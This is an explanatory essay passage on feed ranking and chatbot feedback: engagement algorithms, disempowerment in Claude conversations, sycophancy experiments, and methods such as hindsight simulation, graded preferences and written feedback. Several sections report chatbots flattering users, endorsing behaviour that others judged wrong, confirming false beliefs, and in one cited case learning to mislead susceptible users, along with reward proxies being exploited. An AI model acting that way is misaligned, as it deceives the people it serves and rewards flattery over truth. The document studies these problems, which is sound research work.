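| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
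| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement feed would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations. Readers of the engagement feed felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the increase in happiness but thought the other three emotions would decrease, reasoning that platforms keep what brings people back.

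Milli and colleagues conclude that Twitter's algorithm doesn't cater to users' stated preferences, what they say they want when asked. This is fair for political tweets but too strong for tweets in general, which users said they liked slightly more in the engagement feed. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed, so at least for politics, people's behaviour doesn't match what they say they want.

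The researchers then used the answers to build a new feed. They scored the roughly twenty tweets that each user had judged, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

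When two tweets had the same score, the researchers put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers, rather than the users, had decided that hostility was bad.

The re-ranking had a limited choice of tweets, since Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked about half of the twenty. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. Milli and colleagues note that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between parties, so the changes in readers' opinions may not last.

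The survey answers also may not have been very reflective. Someone answering questions about twenty tweets isn't deliberating very deeply, and may describe the feed she thinks she should want. Her answers are probably closer to considered judgement than her clicks are, but the study doesn't test this.

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests one way that people's clicks can fail to reflect their values. It found that X amplifies content that conflicts with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats. Democrats may reply to posts to argue with them, and the algorithm may treat those replies as a sign of interest and show them more such posts. Twitter's 2023 weights gave a reply 27 times as many points as a like, which makes this explanation plausible, but nobody has yet tested it experimentally.

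Platforms may be able to improve their feeds without giving up much. A two-month experiment (Northwestern University, 2026) compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological feed with one that ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower and made constructive discussion more likely. People saw less toxic content with the new feed and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Conversations with Claude

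Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that other people wrote, a chatbot can tell a user what to think about her own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for harmful cases.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't believe that, or write a public comment on her behalf that doesn't reflect her position.

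It is rarely possible to tell someone's real values from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude models rate each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds. Not correcting a wrong statistic counts as mild distortion of reality, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. For value judgements, a moderate case is a user who regularly has the chatbot decide what is right, and a severe case is one who trusts nobody else's ethical guidance. For actions, a severe case is a user who hands over many decisions in many parts of their life.

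More than 95% of the automatic ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers say their figures aren't precise estimates.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of this kind daily. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

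In most of the distorting conversations, users looked for validation, got it, and built on it, and the chatbot wasn't inventing things. Some users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted the chatbot's answer, while others asked it to script every message in a romance.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held within each subject area, so it isn't merely due to people rating chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

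The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user reporting that she had sent the message Claude drafted and now felt "it wasn't me". Where people had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, the share of thumbs up was well below average. That is only limited evidence that people change their minds once they see the consequences, because the low share partly results from the method. The researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just told a chatbot that she regrets listening to it is unlikely to press thumbs up. Their method would usually exclude users who acted on the advice and never wrote back, or who were content with the result.

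Distorted beliefs were the exception, because ratings stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of the belief, and most still held it. People who are still deceived don't yet see a reason to regret what they did, so they may not change their ratings even after acting on a false belief.

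These ratings come only from people who chose to give a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers warn that these users' conversations may over-represent problematic ones. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Some users may want to hand over decisions, and the researchers accept that this desire could be lasting rather than momentary. In their terms, deferring to someone is disempowering only if the person who defers ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that aren't her own.

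Users' high ratings of disempowering replies matter most if training on them makes chatbots give more such replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses as reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies among its picks didn't change much as the sets grew. So the preference model didn't favour these replies, as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage them either. The prompts were artificial and the program that judged the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

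### Taking the user's side

The Claude study couldn't show how the same person would have responded to different advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in experiments with 2,405 Americans (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

The researchers first checked how often 11 chatbots endorsed what users said they had done. The chatbots did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases in which the community had decided that they were. The chatbots still endorsed the behaviour 51% of the time.

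In two of the experiments, with about 800 people each, participants imagined being in a dispute from that forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, another 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Participants who received sycophantic advice became more convinced they were in the right, and less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

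| | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict | +25% | −10% |

The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis without assuming that the points on their rating scales were evenly spaced. The reply's tone (warm or neutral) had no significant effect on either outcome, and neither did participants' beliefs about whether a person or an AI had written it.

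Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. They had time to think about these ratings, so impulse doesn't explain them well. In the two-selves model, wanting to come back is a sign that the reflective self approves. But these participants wanted to come back to a chatbot that had misled them about who was at fault, at least in the imagined disputes.

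A possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, as the 2025 preprint of the same study reports. A participant might therefore have judged the advice sensibly on the information she had. If so, asking her to think harder about her rating wouldn't help much, because she still wouldn't know the other person's side.

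The experiments measured what people intended to do straight after one conversation, and some participants may have apologised the next day anyway. We also can't tell how many participants in the third experiment were at fault. Someone who had been treated badly might have been right not to apologise, in which case the less sycophantic chatbot would have given her the worse advice. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, which avoid this problem to the extent that we can trust the verdicts of a Reddit forum.

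### Feedback after the consequences

A company could ask for ratings later, when users know how things turned out. But a user who asked for tax advice, for example, may not hear from the tax office for months. By then the user may have forgotten the chat or stopped using the chatbot, and few companies would wait that long to train a model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which has the same difficulty.

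*RLHS* (2025) proposes a shortcut, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It keeps the usual RLHF procedure but shows evaluators a simulation of what happens next before they give feedback. If the chatbot tells the tax user that she can deduct her driving, the simulation might show her claiming the deduction and the tax office rejecting it and sending her a bill. After seeing this, an evaluator who had liked the "yes" would probably prefer the "no".

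The researchers tested this in three simulated consultancy tasks, where a chatbot advises people, and in experiments with human participants. Training on hindsight feedback left users significantly better off than training on immediate feedback. Users also remained highly satisfied, so at least in these settings, a chatbot could please people without misleading them. The benefits partly carried over from one task to another.

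One worry is that the simulator has to detect that the claim is invalid to predict that the tax office will reject it, and a company with such a simulator could simply reward correct answers. Even then, hindsight adds information about how much an error matters. The user would feel very differently afterwards about a wrong answer that cost her two dollars than about one that cost her two thousand.

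Simulation is much less promising for a quarrel between friends. Nobody can say with confidence whether an apology would have saved the friendship, and a language model that tends to take the user's side might also simulate a future in which the user was right. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate when consequences come in many stages, and they suggest simulations that adapt to the person and the situation.

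Real hindsight also has limits. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman that her friend is toxic, and she ends the friendship. A year later she may call it the best decision she ever made, either because the friend really was unkind or because she still believes the chatbot. The Claude users who continued to believe false things gave good ratings for a similar reason.

### Who decides what a user would endorse?

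Every remedy discussed so far assumes that some of a person's preferences deserve more weight than others. Many economists and engineers are wary of that assumption, and the case for relying on people's actual preferences is strong. People know far more about their own lives than a company does. A company that overrules them may be wrong about what is good for them, or may have its own reasons for overruling them. People also have some right to make their own choices, even poor ones. On this view, preferences are the best evidence of welfare we are likely to get, and claiming that users would "really" want something else encourages paternalism.

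When Netflix tried to stop people from rating as critics, it gave less weight to their critical judgments, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues favor what people value on reflection. But if a woman resolves to watch documentaries and then watches sitcoms every night, she may love sitcoms and have made the resolution out of snobbery, though she may also be weak-willed.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as basic. They describe several views that they think dominate work on aligning AI with human values, including that a system with one user should satisfy that user's preferences as fully as possible, and that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences. They point out that even supporters of this approach recognise serious difficulties, including how to combine different people's preferences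 and how to handle preferences that harm others or change over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think solving these problems requires going beyond preferences as the foundation.

The tax user prefers "yes" because she wants to pay what she owes and no more. But "yes" would lead her to pay less than she owes, so her own reason supports telling her "no". A system could work this out from her reason, but not from a record of only which answer she preferred.

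A defender of preferences can reply that she also prefers true answers to false ones, and that this is a better-informed preference. The reply works well here because anyone can check the tax rules. It is less convincing when the information she lacks is disputed, or when learning it would change what she cares about. Someone then has to decide which information counts and which version of her to consult.

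*Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops this point, arguing that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, and that they form some of them while using the system that is supposed to satisfy them. It is then unclear which level should take precedence. If we judge a system by how well it satisfies expressed preferences, we also can't tell whether it respects people or has changed what they want. A feed could score perfectly by showing angry people angry posts, even if it had made them angry.

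Appealing to values instead still requires evidence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues define values as deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, and hold that everyone has to discover their own. They warn that an AI system which substitutes its judgement for the user's may disempower her, however good its intentions. But this principle is hard to apply, as their own test of the preference model shows. If a user left a moral question to the chatbot, the test counted a direct answer as disempowering, while a reply that refused or turned the question back to her own values could pass. Someone who asks whether her email was rude may want an honest opinion, and could reasonably find it patronising to hear that only she can decide.

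Medicine offers a partial model. A doctor controls access to drugs and knows more than the patient, so she could easily impose her own judgement. Medical ethics requires her both to act in the patient's interest and to respect the patient's autonomy, and the profession trains doctors to do both. Which duty matters more when they conflict remains unsettled, but together they rule out aiming for the highest satisfaction score or doing whatever she privately thinks best.

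A wish that a user stated before the conversation, such as "tell me when I'm wrong", is useful evidence of what she would endorse because the chatbot's answer can't have influenced it. Her view afterwards is also useful, because she knows more by then. If the two agree, and she still holds the same view after hearing the case against it, a company has good grounds for acting on it. If they disagree, someone has to choose between them, and a company that earns more when people keep talking to its chatbot shouldn't be the only judge.

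This dispute hardly matters for the tax user, because she would reject the false "yes" as soon as she learned the rule. The man who stays up watching videos can largely settle the question himself by setting a time limit in the afternoon, and the platform can respect that limit without a theory of what is good for him. Quarrels are much harder, because the facts may be in doubt and the advice may change how the user remembers them. The chatbot's answer also affects the friend who never gets an apology, but only the user can rate it.

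## Collecting finer feedback

A company can get more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives by asking people how much better one answer is than another, timing their choices, having them score several qualities separately, or learning from what they write. A platform can also survey its users or change how it counts their votes.

### Asking how much better

Annotators who compare two answers can grade their preference, for example as slightly better, better or much better. Developers first used such grades by modifying the Bradley–Terry loss. Meta's Llama 2 team tried requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores for a stronger preference, such as 3 points for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". Others multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 depending on the grade, or turned each grade into a probability between 65% and 95%. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object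 in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that developers have to make these numbers up, with no theory of how people choose grades to base them on.

They treat the grades as an ordinal scale instead. Their data have seven levels, from −3 if answer A is much worse than B to +3 if it is much better. The reward model scores both answers as usual, and six thresholds divide the possible differences in score into seven segments, one for each level. If A's score is s points above B's, and t is the threshold between level k and the next one up, then:

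P(level k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − s)))

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A scores 2 points above B. The formula gives a 27% chance that an annotator calls A much better, 35% that she calls it better and 20% that she calls it slightly better. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the annotators' grades as probable as possible. It also penalises large thresholds. Without that penalty, training could keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores and thresholds indefinitely, even after every example was in the right segment.

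Grades can correct the error in the earlier example, where a spelling mistake counted seven times as much as a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. Suppose 95% of annotators call the correctly spelled answer slightly better and 5% call it slightly worse, while 60% call the answer with the warning much better and 40% call it slightly worse. With the thresholds above, the best-fitting gap is 0.9 points for the spelling and 2.5 points for the warning.

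Finer grades help less with the students applying to college. If the 80% who are well off rate an answer that mentions the Pell Grant slightly worse, and the other 20% rate it much better, the reward model still scores it lower, by 0.47 points instead of 1.39. This is because a student who could lose thousands of dollars can't give a grade stronger than "much better".

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with plain Bradley–Terry training on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. With one base model and one dataset, their method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for plain training. They also report that the average error shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5. This drop overstates the improvement, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps the scores small and the researchers didn't rescale them before comparing.

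The advantage over the older patches is much smaller. The best version of the researchers' method beat all three patches in seven of twelve comparisons, which covered two datasets, three base models and two tests. On average it scored only 0.2 percentage points above the best patch in each comparison, though that is a demanding standard because nobody knows beforehand which patch will do best. Grades evidently contain useful information, but learned thresholds don't reliably extract more of it than made-up numbers do.

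The method is better than the patched models at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 new comparisons, its predictions were within one level of the annotators' grade 73% of the time, compared with 49% for the best patched model with thresholds fitted after training.

In another test, the researchers moved every training label up or down one level at random. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, going from 84.3% to 84.6%. They take this as a sign that the thresholds absorb such errors. It may also mean that exact grades matter little for picking the better answer, since a shift of one level never reverses a preference.

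### Timing the choice

People often choose faster when their preference is stronger, so a company might learn about preference strength without asking more questions. But response times also depend on the person and the task. Suppose Ana takes 2 seconds over an easy choice and 4 over a close one, while Ben takes 6 and 12. Pooling their times would make Ana's preference in her close choice look stronger than Ben's in his easy one.

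Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by the same annotator about texts of similar length. They also use only the order of the times, because a choice that takes half as long needn't express twice the preference. Within each group, the program sorts the choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps in score. For a group of two, with a gap of g₁ for the faster choice and g₂ for the slower, the model assigns this probability to the observed order:

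P = exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

If the faster choice has a gap of 1.7 and the slower one 0.5, the probability is 42%. With the gaps swapped, it is 17%, so training favours giving the faster choice the larger gap. The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary choice that has a gap of zero and always comes last. Including it pushes the real gaps above zero, so that the preferred answer gets the higher score. For a group with a single choice, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

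Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices and response times. It matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry training while using only 61% to 83% as much data. Most of this benefit disappeared when they shuffled the response times.

Reward models trained with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, did poorly. The researchers suspect that the times were too noisy, because the workers also had to grade their preference, rate several qualities and justify their choice. Using the workers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

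The best signal was agreement among the four people who judged each pair. It raised accuracy by 3 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But the Bradley–Terry model already estimates strength from agreement, so this method would again give the spelling mistake more weight than the drug warning.

The time a chatbot's user takes to give feedback would probably be even harder to interpret than a paid annotator's. The tax user might press thumbs down after three seconds because she is furious, or after ten minutes because a phone call interrupted her.

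### Scoring qualities separately

A single score doesn't show whether an answer is wrong or just long-winded. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark irrelevant or false passages in an answer and to note missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault and rewarded the language model for individual parts of its answer instead of giving one reward at the end. This worked better than training on overall preferences, and the researchers could change the model's behaviour by changing the weights of the rewards.

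Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets apply the same idea to whole answers. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering language models, reports that the first HelpSteer contains 37,120 prompt-response pairs, each rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes HelpSteer2 as having 10,679 prompts with two responses each. The table combines the definitions in *CDR-Bench* (2026) with figures for HelpSteer2 from *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models. The third column shows how reliably one annotator's ratings match the others', and the last shows the correlation between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt.

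| Quality | Meaning | Reliability | Same-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall helpfulness | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| Correctness | Pertinent facts, no errors | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | Consistent and clear expression | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | Intellectual depth needed to write it | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail relative to the request | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Annotators agreed fairly well about helpfulness and correctness but poorly about coherence, perhaps because modern chatbots rarely write incoherently, so the answers differed little. If one answer to a prompt got a high rating for complexity, the other usually did too, so that rating mostly reflects the prompt. Five scores therefore give much less than five times as much information about an answer as one score.

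With separate scores, developers also have to decide how much each quality should count, as Facebook had to with its reactions. But they can change the weights later without collecting new ratings, for example to favour correctness in tax advice and brevity in small talk.

Annotators for the latest dataset in the series make graded comparisons and justify each one in a sentence or two. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) searched these justifications for words associated with the five qualities. Correctness and coherence each came up in about half of them, length or detail in 31%, and complexity in only 9%. So annotators who disagree about how to rate coherence still give it as a reason for preferring one answer to another. They may find it easier to notice that one answer is clearer than to put a number on its clarity.

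Separate scores would only partly fix the tax user's feedback. She could tell the company that the answer was too long, which she can't do with a thumbs up or down. But if she believed her colleague, she would also give the correct "no" a low score for correctness. Ratings of correctness are more useful from people who have time to look things up.

### Learning from what users write

Users often explain what is wrong without being asked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model classified 26.5% of the users' messages as retrying an earlier request and adding feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and only 1.25% as praise.

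It is less clear whether such messages improve training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. For example, if a user asked for a chart and then wrote "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", GPT-4o mini wrote a new answer that took the complaint into account. The researchers trained two small language models on such answers and compared them with models trained on answers that GPT-4o mini had written from the original request alone.

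Using the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test with short questions. It hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, and one model's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained this way learned to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when the request already says exactly what the user wants.

Praise was also a problem, because messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found users congratulating a chatbot for complying with improper requests. A developer who rewarded every answer that users praised would reward some of those answers.

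Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such studies underestimate written feedback because the language models that judge the results overlook the improvements. They planted errors in answers to coding, mathematics and logic questions, then asked two other models to fix the errors with different amounts of help.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash fixed | Qwen3-8B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
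| "This is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The researchers then looked at cases in which Gemini fixed the error only when it had the feedback. A stronger Gemini model, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of these cases. In real conversations the figure was 34%, but it is not very reliable, because the program that decided whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with a human on those conversations. Biased judging may explain part of Liu and colleagues' result but probably not all, since a language model also judged the test on which feedback mostly helped.

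Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested feedback for revision, while Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested it for training, with another model as the critic. A model that learned from step-by-step criticism of its reasoning scored 16 points higher than one that learned only from a binary reward. The training methods also differed, so the more detailed feedback may not explain the whole gap. When the method was the same, training with step-by-step criticism led to scores 5 points higher than training with a reference solution, which suggests that feedback works best when it addresses what the model wrote.

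Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried two ways of learning from real conversations. In one, the model rewrote its answer in response to the user's complaint and was then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the other, a language model summarised each user's tastes from past conversations, and a reward model used the summary to pick the best and worst of 64 answers. Both methods beat the researchers' baselines at following instructions and suiting individual users. The researchers say filtering out poor data is essential.

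The summaries supply the hidden context that the college chatbot lacked. A system told that a student has little money can mention the Pell Grant to her and leave it out for others. The summaries would also help a chatbot identify users who reward flattery. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to mislead the susceptible 2% of its users from much less information.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither rewrites nor a reward model. They show the language model its own answer together with the user's next message, and calculate for each word:

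a = log(probability given the next message / probability without it)

In their example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of "water" fell from 50% to 5%, a would be −2.3, and training would make the word less likely in that position. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would barely have changed, and training would have had almost no effect.

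Training on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback improved an 8-billion-parameter model on all five of the researchers' main measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and lowered the score for mathematics and coding by 0.6 points. A smaller model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding.

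This method relies on how a complaint changes the model's own probabilities. Suppose the tax user writes, "My colleague deducts his. Are you sure?" A chatbot that tends to give in under pressure will assign "no" a lower probability after this message, and training will then make it less likely to say "no" to the next person, who hasn't objected. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish good influences from bad ones. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback, which might help if the model followed them.

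### Surveys and separate votes

A platform can choose whom to survey, whereas buttons record only the opinions that users choose to give. For example, the platform can ask a random sample of users "Do you want to see more posts like this?", train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to each post's ranking score.

Surveying randomly chosen users can correct errors that more button presses can't. In the earlier example, one of two equally popular answers got twice as many hearts as the other. If 400 randomly chosen users rated each answer, the company would estimate approval at about 80% for both, with a typical error of 2 percentage points. Many people ignore surveys, but the company knows whom it asked, so it can give more weight to ratings from groups that seldom reply. This works only if the people who reply resemble the rest of their group.

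On LessWrong, a discussion forum, readers can vote a comment up or down for its quality and separately mark whether they agree with it, whereas a like combines the two. Only the quality vote affects a comment's position, so a reader can help others find a good argument even if she rejects its conclusion.

A chatbot could similarly ask whether an answer was clear and whether it was what the user had hoped to hear. The tax user might then press "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, and the company wouldn't mistake her disappointment for a fault in the answer. This would work only if she kept the two questions separate while annoyed. LessWrong's readers may find that easier than most people do, because they chose to join a forum for careful argument.

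### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes is a feature of X that lets users attach corrections or context to posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows those that people with different viewpoints find helpful. This is called bridging. X predicts each rating with the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term captures viewpoint. It is positive if f_u and f_n have the same sign, meaning the note appeals to people like this rater. A program finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, with penalties for large values, so nobody has to label users as left or right. X decides whether to show a note mainly by its i_n.

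Suppose 100 equally generous raters rate two notes. Ninety have an f_u of +1 and ten have an f_u of −1. We ignore the penalties.

| | Majority approves | Minority approves | Plain average | Average without viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Note A wins a simple vote because most raters share its viewpoint. Under the formula, that shared viewpoint accounts for its success, so it gets an f_n of 0.4 and a μ + i_n of only 0.5. Note B wins under the formula because it has an f_n of zero and a μ + i_n of 0.7.

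Bridging counteracts a lopsided audience and makes it less rewarding to write for one's own side, but it doesn't test whether a note is true. A false tax tip could score very well if people of every political persuasion wanted to believe it. Organised users could also imitate their opponents' ratings until the program assigned them the opposite viewpoint, then approve the notes they wanted to promote.

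The method would be hard to apply to chatbots, because it needs ratings of the same text from many people, while a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user. A company could have a varied group rate a fixed set of answers and train a reward model on the results. That would again rely on annotators, but no single group's taste could decide the outcome.

### What the extra detail costs

Detailed questions take time, and fewer people answer them, as Netflix's switch from stars to thumbs suggests. Those who do answer a long form are likely to be unusually pleased, angry or conscientious. If a five-part form collects a tenth as many responses as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and from less typical users, the company may learn more from each response but less about its users as a whole.

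People also use scales differently. One user's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", and a program that learns one set of thresholds for everyone will be wrong about both. Comparing each person only with herself, as Kaufmann and colleagues do with response times, removes this problem, but it requires many ratings from each person, and most chatbot users rate too few answers.

Written feedback is the most intrusive kind. The tax user's follow-up might reveal her employer, her income and what her colleague claims on his tax return, while her thumbs-down shows only that something displeased her. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that training on conversations requires transparency and consent. Both matter more when a company produces long-term summaries of users' tastes, because it must keep or process each person's history to do so.

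A finer score is still a proxy, and training can exploit it just as it can exploit a coarse one. If annotators can't check facts, a reward for correctness will favour answers that sound correct. A reward for brevity will favour leaving out caveats, including important ones. Splitting the reward into parts makes such failures easier to spot because developers can see which score has risen, but they also need a separate measure of the real quality.

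### When a thumb is enough

Many decisions don't need the extra detail. Suppose a software update breaks file uploads, and the share of thumbs-down ratings rises from 20% to 30%. With 1,000 ratings before and after, an increase that large would almost never happen by chance. The company can start looking for a fault without knowing how strongly each user feels, and it will probably find this one by reading a few dozen of the conversations. Coarse feedback can also guide the model. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the feedback "this is wrong" alone raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by 10 points.

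Thumbs ratings can also show which of two versions of a chatbot people like better, if the company assigns users to the versions at random and gives everyone the same buttons. Accidental presses and differences between users then affect both versions about equally. The comparison becomes unreliable if one version changes which users press the buttons, for example by being chattier, or if the company has trained one version to get thumbs-up ratings.

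A company could reasonably show everyone the thumbs and ask a small random sample of users for details. The sample should include people who pressed thumbs up and people who pressed nothing, because questioning only dissatisfied users would miss those who were happy with a false answer. The company also needs someone to check the facts, because even detailed questions about satisfaction won't reveal an error the user didn't notice.
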